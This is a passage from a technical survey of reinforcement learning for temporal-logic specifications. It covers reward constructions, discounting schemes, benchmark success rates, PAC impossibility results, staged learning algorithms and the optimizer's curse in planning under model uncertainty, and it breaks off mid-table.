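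*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) refuted the claim with two small examples. In the first, an agent starts in one corner of a square of four cells. It can either rest or go to a neighbouring cell chosen at random. One neighbour is labelled g₀, the other is labelled g₁, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The specification requires the agent to settle forever in either g₀ or g₁ and never to enter the forbidden corner.

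An agent that goes once and then rests always succeeds. But the two ways of succeeding belong to different Rabin pairs, and each reward function gives reward for only one of them. An agent rewarded for g₀ that lands on g₁ will therefore go again. If both directions are equally likely, it then enters the forbidden corner with probability 1/2, and its policy succeeds with probability 2/3 overall. Rewarding g₁ instead gives the same result.

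The second example has the same structure as the choice between A and B. Its only Rabin pair has an empty bad set, so the agent never incurs a loss and increasing R₋ has no effect.

### A small chance of ending with success

Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic one that is safe to use in a product, so there are no Rabin pairs to choose between. They then changed the product so that on every accepting step, the run ends in a new final state with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before. The parameter ζ is between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. The only reward is 1, for reaching the final state.

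The agent now has an ordinary MAXPROB problem, with the final state as its goal. A run that would contain infinitely many accepting steps almost surely ends in the final state, however small the chance at each step. A run that would contain only n accepting steps ends there with probability 1 − ζⁿ. The score of a policy is therefore

(satisfaction probability) + (probability of violation) · (average of 1 − ζⁿ over the violating runs).

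The second term is the error, since it gives a violating run partial credit for the accepting steps it made before the violation. Speed no longer matters, so A scores 1 and B scores 0.9 plus any partial credit from its failed runs.

The error shrinks as ζ approaches 1. Let f be the largest average number of accepting steps that any policy makes before its runs settle into an end component, and let δ be the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. (Both consider only policies that fix one action per state of the product.) The highest-scoring policy has the highest satisfaction probability if

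(1 − ζ) · f < δ.

If some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, any ζ works, because a violating run always scores less than 1.

When the best probability is just below 1, δ can be tiny, which makes the condition strict. Suppose one policy satisfies a specification with probability 0.9999, and its failing runs contain no accepting steps. Another succeeds with probability 0.999 and fails only after n accepting steps. With ζ = 0.99, the second policy scores higher once n reaches 230. A designer can't check the condition in advance, because f and δ depend on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know. The next section explains why no choice of reward avoids this dependence entirely.

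A value of ζ that works in theory may still be hard to learn with. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with two chains of states. The first has accepting steps throughout but ends in a loop with none, and the second has none until it reaches an accepting loop. Only the second satisfies the specification, with probability 1, so any ζ should work in theory. But if the first chain had 20 accepting steps, ζ = 0.5 would give it a score of 0.999999, compared with 1 for the second. With a low ζ, Q-learning gave both chains the same value, and the policy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. It needed a higher ζ to settle on the second chain. But a high ζ makes rewards rare. With ζ = 0.9999, an episode of 80 steps ends in the final state less than 1% of the time, even if every step is accepting.

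They ran the method on 21 small models and confirmed the learned probabilities with a model checker. In 19 of the models, the highest achievable satisfaction probability is 1, so the tests give little evidence about cases where some failure is unavoidable.

The learned values can also tie. In an accepting loop, an action that makes no progress has the same value as one that leads to the next accepting step, as in the wait-or-go example. The tool chooses at random among the actions that tie for best. At least one of them always makes progress, so the agent almost surely takes such an action eventually.

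### Discount factors that depend on the state

Discounting can produce the same score if it applies only at accepting steps. Voloshin and colleagues call this eventual discounting. Every accepting step earns 1, the discount factor is γ at accepting steps, and it is 1 everywhere else. A run with n accepting steps is then worth

1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ),

however long it takes between them, and a run with infinitely many is worth 1 / (1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 1 − γⁿ and 1, which are the scores from the random ending with ζ = γ. The two constructions therefore rank policies identically.

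Their guarantee bounds the loss. A policy that maximizes the eventually discounted reward has a satisfaction probability within

2 · ln(1/γ) · O

of the best possible, where O is the largest average number of accepting steps that any policy makes in its violating runs. If O is 50, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a bound of about 1, which guarantees nothing. With γ = 0.9999 the bound is 0.01. To bring it down to 0.0009, the difference between the careful and exhaustive plans, γ has to be at least 0.999991.

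In a finite product, O is finite because we need only consider policies that fix one action per state. With continuous states and infinitely many policies, O may be infinite, since some policies may complete the task arbitrarily many times before failing. Voloshin and colleagues describe these policies as indistinguishable from the best ones "until the heat death of the universe".

In the security robot's endless task, for example, the satisfaction probability is 0 if each lap of the circuit carries even a one-in-a-million risk of entering the restricted area. With γ = 0.99, such a circuit still scores 0.9999. A different circuit that carries no risk, but which the robot reaches only with probability 0.99, scores 0.99 if failed attempts earn nothing. The learner picks the risky circuit unless γ is above about 0.9999. Many people would make the same choice, but the risk-free circuit is more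 likely to satisfy the formula.

Leaving the other steps undiscounted brings back the problem with waiting. In the wait-or-go example, suppose the agent's first attempt at going succeeds and raises the estimate for going to 1. If the agent then tries waiting, the estimate for waiting also rises towards 1. Later failures lower the estimate for going to 0.9, but the estimate for waiting depends only on the larger of the two estimates, which is now its own. It never falls back to 0.9, so a greedy agent waits forever.

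A second discount factor, slightly below 1, removes this problem, because each further wait then lowers the estimate. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a scheme of this kind and state that learning with it converges to a policy that effectively maximizes the satisfaction probability. An accepting step earns 1 − γ_B and has the discount factor γ_B. Every other step earns nothing and has a discount factor γ that is much closer to 1. In a loop with m ordinary steps between accepting ones, the value is

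(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γᵐ) ≈ 1 / (1 + m · (1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B)).

The loop's value should be 1, since the loop satisfies the formula. Both discount factors must therefore approach 1, and γ must do so faster, so that (1 − γ) / (1 − γ_B) approaches 0. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, a loop with one ordinary step between accepting ones has a value of 0.999, but a loop with 100 has a value of only 0.91. The agent would therefore prefer reaching the first loop with probability 0.92 to reaching the second with certainty. The scheme reduces the preference for faster loops but does not remove it.

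### Replaying experience with a different memory

All these rewards are sparse. An agent that has to visit a yellow and a red zone in turn receives no reward until it has visited both, and it may never do this if it starts by moving at random.

Voloshin and colleagues get more training data from each step by using the fact that the environment doesn't depend on the automaton's memory. Suppose the agent drives into the red zone when, according to its memory, yellow is due next. The step earns no reward, but it would have completed the round if red had been due. Because the designer knows the automaton, the algorithm can compute the result for every possible memory value and store them all as training data. It also stores the automaton's optional jumps. Each stored transition is a correct sample from the product MDP, so the extra data doesn't bias Q-learning.

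Algorithms that learn from whole runs instead of single steps need a variant that recomputes the entire run once for each possible starting memory state and each moment when a jump was available.

They tested this on two grid games, a point moving in a plane with coloured zones, and a simplified driving simulator. Learning was faster with the extra data in every environment except the driving simulator. They judged the final policies by looking at sample runs, and wrote that computing the probability that such a policy satisfies the specification is an open problem unless there are finitely many states and actions.

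### Neural networks and robots

For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, a neural network has to replace the table of estimates, and the guarantees above no longer fully apply. Recent methods mostly address sparse rewards and safety.

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) splits the automaton into subgoals that mark progress and conditions that must hold to avoid failure. One network estimates the reward, and a second estimates the lowest safety margin the run will reach, where a negative margin means a violation. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated margin is above 0. To make rewards less sparse, the algorithm relabels failed attempts as if the place the agent reached had been its subgoal.

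They trained five policies for each combination of task and simulated robot and ran each policy 16 times. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit two places in order | 83.8 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Visit two places in any order | 98.8 | 92.5 | 98.8 |
| Reach a place, never enter a zone | 100 | 95.0 | 85.0 |
| Avoid a zone until the first place, then visit a second | 60.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 |
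| Alternate between two places forever, never enter a zone | 62.5 | 82.5 | 77.5 |

Two older methods almost always failed on the three tasks with a forbidden zone, succeeding at most 15% of the time. On the point mass, however, one of them did better on both tasks without a zone, with success rates of 98.8% and 100%. The 60% result has a standard deviation of 54.8 points across five trained policies, which is possible only if three of them always succeeded and two never did. For the endless task, a run counted as a success if it completed one round and stayed safe for 1,000 steps, which is much less than the formula requires.

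The relabelling mattered most. Without it, average success on the first four tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. A policy for a robot arm in a cabinet succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and Manganaris and colleagues then used it on a real arm.

The method handles only formulas that have a deterministic Büchi automaton, which excludes "eventually stay here forever". Its safety rule also doesn't limit the chance of a violation when outcomes are random, because it constrains only the average of the lowest margin. An action that leads to a margin of 0.5 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1 has an average of 0.35, so the rule allows it despite a 10% chance of violation.

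In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) avoid using an automaton. They train one network to predict, from the history so far, whether the run will satisfy the specification. A second network chooses actions using the current state and the first network's internal features, which replace the automaton's memory.

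Actor-Predictor was tested on a simulated four-legged robot that had to keep visiting two landmarks, respond to a third by going to a fourth, and avoid a fifth and another moving robot. Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.091. Cycle experience replay, a method by Shah and colleagues that rewards partial progress around the automaton's cycles, earned 0.072, and the replay method of Voloshin and colleagues earned 0.057. Actor-Predictor learned the most slowly of the three. The rewards count completed rounds, so they don't measure how often the robot broke a rule.

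In a second task, the agent had to complete one errand n times and then another errand n times, for n as large as possible. No finite automaton can check this for every n. Four of five trained policies reached n = 9, and the fifth reached n = 1. Cycle experience replay, using an automaton that needed 137 states to count to 15, reached n = 2.

The proof that the features can replace the memory assumes that the chances of success under different memory values differ by more than four times the predictor's error. This condition is hard to meet when success is almost certain. If the agent succeeds with probability 0.9999 when blue is due next and 0.99995 when green is, the predictor's error must be below about 0.0000125. In practice the features held more information than the proof needs. On the four-legged robot, a simple classifier recovered the automaton's memory from them more than 99.5%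 of the time.

A correct specification can also be too coarse to learn from. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) give the example of a route through nine rooms whose halfway region contains a spot from which the agent can't recover. Reaching any part of the region counts as progress, including that spot. Their tool samples runs, finds the starting points in the region from which the agent fails, and removes them from the region. Any run that satisfies the narrower specification also satisfies the original, so the change is safe, but the tool can remove only the failure points that appear in its samples.

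### One policy for many specifications

The methods described so far learn one specification at a time. DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) trains a single policy on many specifications. It extracts sequences of subgoals from the automaton and gives the policy an encoding of them, so the policy can attempt formulas it was not trained on.

Guo and colleagues compared DeepLTL with four similar methods in SpecRLBench. The agents move on a grid of letters, drive among coloured zones or control a robot arm, and the positions of letters and zones change from run to run. Each result is an average over five trained policies, with 100 runs per policy. GenZ-LTL, the most successful method, gives its policy only the current subgoal and treats safety as a hard constraint. The table shows success rates, with violation rates in brackets. The remaining runs hit the time limit.

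| Environment | Specifications | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | as in training | 0.83 (0.03) | 0.98 (0.00) |
| Letters | new | 0.70 (0.03) | 0.94 (0.00) |
| Zones | as in training | 0.84 (0.09) | 0.98 (0.01) |
| Zones | new | 0.71 (0.13) | 0.96 (0.01) |
| Robot arm | as in training | 0.98 (0.01) | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Robot arm | new | 0.95 (0.02) | 1.00 (0.00) |

New specifications lowered the success rate of almost every method. LTL2Action, an older method that encodes the formula itself, dropped the most, from 58% to 4% on the zones. Longer sequences of subgoals and longer lists of places to avoid also lowered success rates. When two robots shared a task using policies trained for one robot, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69% to 80% of runs and DeepLTL in 51% to 63%.

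Endless tasks were harder to do safely. On zone tasks such as the blue-and-green patrol from the previous section, DeepLTL entered a forbidden zone in 34% of runs and GenZ-LTL in 4%. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to DeepLTL's safety threshold, whose best value varies between specifications.

### How far these rates are from 1

A finite run can show that an agent has broken a rule, but not that it will keep the rule forever. For endless tasks, SpecRLBench therefore reports violations and the number of accepting steps instead of a success rate. If GenZ-LTL's 4% risk of violation per episode stayed constant, the chance of at least one violation would be about 34% over ten episodes and would approach 1 as the run continued. The probability of satisfying the specification forever would then be 0, even though about 96% of episodes would have no violation.

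For tasks that end, the best method on the zones fails about 200 times in 10,000 attempts on specifications like those it trained on. That is twice the failure rate of the least safe of the three plans in the first section. The tasks aren't comparable, but the scale of the failure rates is, and these agents' rate is still far larger than the difference in failure rate between a careful plan and an exhaustive one.

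Even 500 runs without a failure would not settle that choice, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence. The 500 runs also come from five separately trained policies with 100 runs each, and 100 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3% for any one policy. Showing that a single policy fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

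## What learning can and cannot guarantee

Tests like these evaluate one finished policy. A stronger guarantee would be that the learning algorithm will probably find a nearly optimal policy within a number of samples fixed in advance. This is called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee.

A policy is ε-optimal if its satisfaction probability is at most ε below the highest possible. An algorithm has a PAC guarantee if, for any ε and δ, there is a number N such that after N samples it outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. N can depend on ε, δ, the specification and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

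Learning algorithms with probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees exist for discounted rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that none can exist for reaching a goal, or for most other LTL specifications. At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that none can exist for reaching a goal or for avoiding a forbidden state.

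### Two models that look the same

Yang and colleagues explain the difficulty with two models. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions, "push" and "pull", and each action leaves it there with probability 1 − p. In model 1, pushing leads to the goal with probability p and pulling leads to a dead end with probability p. In model 2, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

An agent that always pushes succeeds almost surely in model 1 and fails almost surely in model 2. For any policy, the probabilities of reaching the goal in the two models add up to 1, because the agent leaves the starting state with the same probability whichever action it takes, and every exit that is a success in one model is a failure in the other. So no policy is ε-optimal in both models when ε is below 1/2.

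If p is one in a billion, a million samples include an exit with a probability of only about 0.1%. Without an exit, the data are the same in both models, so the learner can only guess. In at least one model, it then fails with probability at least 1/2 · (1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be at most δ, the number of samples must satisfy

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 samples for p = 0.001 and 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N works for every model. The result holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

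Discounted rewards avoid the problem because they make rare events unimportant. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, the right action has a value of only about 0.0000001 when p is one in a billion. Both actions are then nearly optimal, so the learner doesn't need to tell them apart.

The same argument applies to every specification that cannot always be checked within a fixed number of steps. For "visit a again and again", we can label the starting state and the goal with a, but not the dead end, so that satisfying the formula means reaching the goal. Yang and colleagues prove that a PAC guarantee is possible for an LTL formula exactly when the formula can always be checked within some fixed number of steps. Adding a deadline, such as "reach the goal within 100 steps", therefore restores the guarantee but changes the task. If p is one in a billion, pushing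 and pulling would both almost always miss the deadline, so either would count as nearly optimal.

In experiments with p between 0.1 and 0.001, three existing learning algorithms, including those of Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues, needed more samples at smaller p to have a 90% chance of finding a policy within 0.1 of the best.

The theorem rules out a single sample size that works for all environments, but it does not imply that learning fails in a particular environment. Alur and colleagues point out that existing algorithms work well in practice and suggest that realistic models may have extra structure that makes them learnable.

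### No faithful translation into discounted reward

Several reward schemes in the previous section need settings that suit the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, avoids this requirement if the model stays unchanged.

Their proof uses an agent with two actions. "Go" leads to the goal, and "wait" leads to a state where the agent stays forever. Any valid reward must make going better by some margin. Now suppose going fails with a tiny probability, and the waiting state leads to the goal with an even smaller probability at each step. Waiting now succeeds almost surely, so it is the better choice. But success comes so late that the discounted reward for waiting hardly changes, and the agent still prefers to go.

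A scheme may also change the model, for example by ending runs at random, as Hahn and colleagues do. Even when the optimal policy under such a scheme maximizes the satisfaction probability, a learner usually finds only a nearly optimal one. Alur and colleagues therefore call a translation robust if for every ε > 0 there is an ε′ > 0 such that any policy within ε′ of the best reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. They prove that no such step-by-step translation into discounted reward is robust for all specifications.

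This is because a tiny change in a model's transition probabilities can cause a large change in the probability of satisfying the specification. In an example they adapt from earlier work, one action keeps the agent safe for certain and the other leads to certain disaster. Suppose the learner estimates both probabilities as slightly below 1. Under this estimate, repeating the safe action eventually ends in disaster, while the other action has a small chance of lasting safety. The best policy for the estimate therefore chooses the disastrous action, and its true success probability is 0, however small the error. With discounted rewards, a small enough error in the model causes only a small loss.

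### Knowledge that restores the guarantee

A learner can get a PAC guarantee if it knows a lower bound p on the probability of every possible transition. The chance that a possible transition never appears in n tries of its action is then at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, 688 tries bring this bound below 0.001.

The learner can then work out which transitions exist and use the graph searches from earlier sections to find traps and dead ends. Palasamudram and colleagues report that Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger gave a PAC algorithm of this kind in 2019. Yang and colleagues note that the algorithm can also run for a fixed time and return a policy with the smallest ε it can guarantee, although that ε may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

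Knowing only which transitions are possible doesn't limit how many samples a learner may need. Suppose an action leaves the starting state once in a billion tries, and then leads to the goal or to a dead end in unknown proportions. The learner knows both outcomes are possible but still needs billions of samples to estimate the proportions. If it also knows the smallest nonzero transition probability, it can bound the number of samples it needs.

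Other quantities can play the same role. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2023 algorithm by Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi that relies on the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before a policy's long-run behaviour shows. They also cite a 2024 algorithm by Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee that relies on the expected conditional distance, roughly the average number of steps that successful runs take. In the two-model example, both quantities are about 1/p.

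These guarantees hold only if the user supplies a correct lower bound on the system's nonzero transition probabilities. Someone who builds a simulator can read off its smallest probability, but nobody can do this for a physical machine with unknown faults. If the user declares a bound of 0.01 and a fault has probability 0.000001, 688 tries will miss the fault more than 99.9% of the time, and the guarantee no longer holds.

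### Guarantees in the limit

Without such knowledge, a learner can still guarantee that its policies approach the best satisfaction probability as the number of samples grows. This is consistent with the impossibility result because p is fixed in any particular model. The agent therefore eventually sees an exit, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

Alur and colleagues left open whether any algorithm achieves this for all of LTL. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that one does, by translating specifications into average reward per step. With a reward of 1 for every step after the goal is reached, a run's long-run average is 1 if it reaches the goal, however late, and 0 if it never does.

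Other specifications need a reward with memory. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then stays away takes the same transitions as a car that never visits, apart from a few early ones. If the reward depends only on the current transition, both cars have the same long-run average reward.

In endless tasks, a learner can also maximize its reward without satisfying the specification. If the security robot earned 1 for every step it spent in its circuit, it could earn the maximum by resting in the Hall forever and never checking the door. Le and colleagues instead fix one action for each state of an accepting component, such that repeating these actions satisfies the specification. Only a run that eventually commits to these actions earns an average reward of 1. They first explain the construction for a learner that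 knows which transitions are possible, then remove that assumption.

Their algorithm learns the policy by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1. No single discount factor works for every model, but the sequence eventually passes the value that a given model needs. Palasamudram and colleagues object that the method has not been implemented and that the discount factors don't show when the policy becomes optimal.

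Another kind of guarantee concerns regret, the total shortfall of the policies the agent used while learning, compared with always using the best one. An algorithm is regret-free if the average shortfall per episode approaches 0. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) presents such an algorithm for LTL. Palasamudram and colleagues consider this weaker than convergence in the limit, because a regret-free agent may use bad policies infinitely often. For example, an agent that used a bad policy only in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would still be regret-free. However, a bound on regret can limit the total shortfall after a finite number of episodes, which convergence in the limit does not.

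### Guessing the smallest probability in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues turn the PAC approach into a guarantee in the limit by guessing the missing number. Their algorithm, published in 2026, works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2ᵏ, and aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. Each stage has five steps:

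1. Simulate many runs. At each step, take an action that looked best in the previous stage or, with a small fixed probability, a random one. End a run when it reaches the goal or seems to be stuck in a trap.
2. Add the observed transitions to the counts from earlier stages.
3. Find the traps among the observed transitions and collapse them.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities, reduce each by a safety margin, and compute lower and upper values by interval iteration. The probability removed by the margins counts as failure in the lower values and as success in the upper ones.
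5. Output a policy that is greedy for the upper values.

In early stages, the guess 1/2ᵏ for the smallest transition probability may be too high, and the algorithm may miss transitions. Once 1/2ᵏ is below the true value, the PAC guarantee holds in every later stage.

The policies also become exactly optimal, because 1/2ᵏ eventually falls below the gap between the best goal probability and the next best among policies that fix one action per state. From then on, stage k outputs a suboptimal policy with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the algorithm almost surely outputs only optimal policies after some finite stage.

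For the three plans from the first section, the smallest probability is 0.0001, the exhaustive plan's chance of failure, and the guess falls below it in stage 14. The gap of 0.0009 between the careful and exhaustive plans requires only stage 11, so the guarantee of optimality begins at stage 14. Adding the fourth plan, with goal probability 0.9999004, shrinks the gap to 0.0000004 and delays the guarantee to stage 22. The chance of a wrong policy in stage 22 or any later stage is less than one in two million.

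Palasamudram and colleagues describe this as stronger than ordinary convergence in the limit. But the two are equivalent for a learner that only outputs policies with one fixed action per state, because the values of those policies can't approach the maximum without eventually reaching it. Their analysis adds a formula for the stage in terms of the model's probabilities. The learner still has no access to the gap, so it can't determine when it has passed that stage.

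### What the experiments showed

Palasamudram and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine standard verification models, with ten trials of up to 36 hours each. The policies settled at or near the best goal probability after a median of two stages. The slowest model, Pacman, took seven stages. In a model with 27,766 states, the algorithm found an optimal policy after visiting only 3.9% of them. The number of samples ranged from 55 to 569 million.

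The bounds that prove a policy is optimal took much longer to converge than the policies did. In the dining philosophers model, the policy was optimal by stage 2, but the bounds only began to close around stage 16.

The proof doesn't cover the program they ran. The theory requires a number of simulations they call "astronomically large", so they used far fewer. They also replaced the test for traps with a rule of thumb and added a stopping rule. Even without these changes, the guarantee wouldn't cover a policy in stage 2 if the model had a transition with a probability below 1/4.

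The nine models also don't include a case where the best goal probability is close to 1 but below it. The best probability is 1 in six models, about 0.5 in two, and 0 in one, where every policy is optimal.

### Why small gaps are expensive

In theory, the gap can be tiny even in a small model. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that, if all probabilities are fractions, two policies with different values differ by at least

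(2D)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the largest common denominator needed for any one action's probabilities. For the delivery robot, with four states, three actions and D = 20, the formula gives about 10⁻⁴¹, which the algorithm reaches in stage 136. The real gap between the detour and the shortcut is 0.15, and stage 5 is enough. The formula shows that the gap can't be zero, but it's a poor guide to when learning will finish.

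When the true gap is small, the algorithm needs many samples to measure it. Its safety margin after n samples of an action is √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), so a gap half as large takes about four times as many samples. The table shows roughly how many attempts at each plan it takes to tell two plans apart. One column uses the algorithm's margin with δ = 0.05. The other accounts for failures being rare, and requires the gap to be twice the typical random error in the measured difference.

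| Plans compared | Gap | Attempts per plan, algorithm's margin | Attempts per plan, using rarity of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and exhaustive | 0.0009 | 9 million | 5,400 |
| Exhaustive and fourth | 0.0000004 | 46 trillion | 5 billion |

The algorithm uses the same margin for an outcome with probability 0.5 as for one with probability 0.0001, so it takes more attempts than necessary when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A tighter margin would cut the attempts in both rows by a factor of more than 1,000, but the learner would still need five billion attempts at each plan. Each plan would fail about 500,000 times before the learner could tell which one has one fewer failure per 2.5 million attempts.

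## Overconfident success probabilities when the model is uncertain

A planner usually works with a model estimated from limited data. It finds the policy most likely to reach the goal in that model and reports that probability as the chance of success. The reported probability tends to be too high, even if the solver makes no numerical error and every estimate in the model is unbiased (correct on average).

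### The best of twenty plans

Suppose 20 plans each succeed with probability 0.9, and an engineer tries each one 50 times. A plan's observed success rate averages 0.9, with a typical error of about 0.04. The planner picks the plan with the highest observed rate. That rate averages 0.97, so the planner reports a 3% risk of failure on average when the true risk is 10%. In about one case in ten, at least one plan succeeds in all 50 trials and the planner reports zero risk.

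The planner has picked the plan that was luckiest in the trials, and that luck doesn't carry over. If the engineer tries the chosen plan another 50 times, its success rate in the new trials averages 0.9.

James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect "the optimizer's curse" in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the effect does not depend on the example. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. The estimate for c is at least as high as b's, and the true value of c is at most b's, so c's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as b's does. The estimate for b is unbiased, so its excess averages 0, and the excess for c therefore averages at least 0.

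The size of the excess depends on the number of options and how different they are. In Smith and Winkler's examples, all options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The chosen option's estimate is then too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Differences in true value reduce the excess. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed the error.

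The excess is also smaller when the options share errors. If every plan uses the same road, a mistake about that road raises or lowers all the estimates together, so picking the highest estimate adds no bias from that mistake.

In an MDP the planner chooses an action in every state, so the curse can apply many times in one policy. Suppose a task has five stages, each with 20 actions that succeed with probability 0.9, and the engineer tries each action 50 times. At every stage the planner picks the action with the highest observed success rate, which averages about 0.97. It therefore reports a goal probability of 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86 on average, while the true value is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

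### Promised and achieved profit

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) measured the effect in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, using data from a company that sells clothes by catalogue. Their MDP has 64 states, which summarize a customer's past purchases, and two actions, to mail a catalogue or not. The reward is profit, with a discount factor of 0.98 per mailing date.

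They estimated the model from part of the data, computed the best policy for that model, and evaluated that policy on the rest of the data. With 1.6 million observations in the first part, the predicted profit was too high by an average of about $2.10 per customer, or 6.3% of the best achievable profit of $33.59. The company's existing policy earned $28.54, so the error was about two-fifths of the largest possible improvement.

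The bias came from the optimization. When Mannor and colleagues estimated the profit of the company's existing policy from 250 separate samples of about 657,000 observations, the estimates averaged $28.65, not significantly different from $28.54.

Estimation errors also led to worse policies. With a fifth of the data, the planner overstated its policy's profit by 1.6% on average, and the policy earned 0.9% less than the best one. Evaluating the policy on separate data corrects the profit estimate but doesn't improve the policy.

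A second estimate from separate data can also fail to correct the first. Mannor and colleagues warn that if both estimates rely on the same wrong assumption about the form of the model, they contain the same error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that evaluations that use a fitted model to predict the results of decisions nobody made can report large benefits that don't exist, even if the model is accurate, past decisions were random and the evaluators split the data. New runs of the chosen plan avoid this difficulty because they measure its success directly.

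### When a plan has never failed

Estimates of rare failures are especially unreliable because a plan may never fail in the trials. If a plan fails with probability f, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once f is greater than about 3/n, since ln(0.05) ≈ −3. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, or 6% for 50 trials.

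The rule applies to a plan that the engineer picked before the trials. If 20 plans each fail 6% of the time and the engineer tries each one 50 times, the chance that at least one succeeds every time is about 60%. To correct for choosing a plan after seeing the results, the engineer can divide the 5% error probability among the 20 plans. The limit on the failure probability then becomes about 6/n for n trials. For 50 trials, the exact limit is 11%.

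A MAXPROB planner that uses only observed success rates ignores how many times each plan has been tried. Suppose a well-tested plan has failed 30 times in 30,000 attempts and a new plan has succeeded in all 100 of its attempts. The observed rates are 0.999 and 1, so the planner picks the new plan. But the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is only 97% for the new plan, compared with 99.86% for the old one. The new plan would need about 2,200 attempts without a failure to match the old plan's bound.

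### Errors that grow over long runs

A small error in one transition probability can cause a large error in the goal probability when a run repeats that transition many times. If an agent must complete 1,000 steps, each with an estimated success probability of 0.9999, its estimated probability of reaching the goal is 0.90. If the true success probability per step is 0.999, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.37.

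The goal probability is even more sensitive to model errors when the agent can retry. Suppose an action leads to the goal with probability 0.001 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent can retry forever, so the goal probability is 1. Now suppose the real system also has a 0.0005 chance of reaching a dead end on each try. The goal probability is then 0.001 / 0.0015 ≈ 0.67, although no transition probability in the model was off by more than 0.0005. An engineer who samples the action 1,000 times has a 61% chance of never seeing the dead end.

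Estimating transition probabilities by counting gives any transition that never occurred in the data a probability of 0. Mannor and colleagues treat such transitions as impossible and note that this adds a bias they don't account for. This can completely change the computed goal probability, because the graph searches that find states with P* equal to 0 or 1 depend only on which transitions are possible.

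Overconfidence is most extreme for endless tasks. Suppose the security robot is already in its circuit, and the model leaves out a one-in-a-million risk per lap of entering the restricted area. The planner computes a satisfaction probability of 1, but the true probability is 0. The robot would have an even chance of completing 690,000 laps without entering the area, so a test of 10,000 laps would miss the problem 99% of the time.

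Discounting reduces this error, but goal probability is undiscounted. In the catalogue data, the average error in a fixed policy's estimated profit was 0.12% with a discount factor of 0.5 and 2.38% with 0.996.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

One remedy is to give the planner a set of plausible models instead of a single estimate. A robust MDP has a set U(s, a) of possible transition probabilities for each state s and action a. In an interval MDP, each probability has a lower and an upper limit. The planner looks for the policy whose goal probability is highest in the worst model, which course slides from the makers of the model checker PRISM write as a maximum over policies of a minimum over models. The update for a non-goal state becomes

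V(s) = max (over actions a) min (over p in U(s, a)) Σ (over next states s′) p(s′) · V(s′).

For intervals, the inner minimum is easy to compute:

1. Give every next state its lowest allowed probability.
2. Distribute the remaining probability, starting with the next state of lowest value and filling each one up to its upper limit before moving on.

The delivery robot at Track had a 0.9 probability of reaching its goal when the model was exact. Suppose the engineer knows only the ranges in the table. Let V be the value of Track.

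| Next state | Value | Allowed range | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
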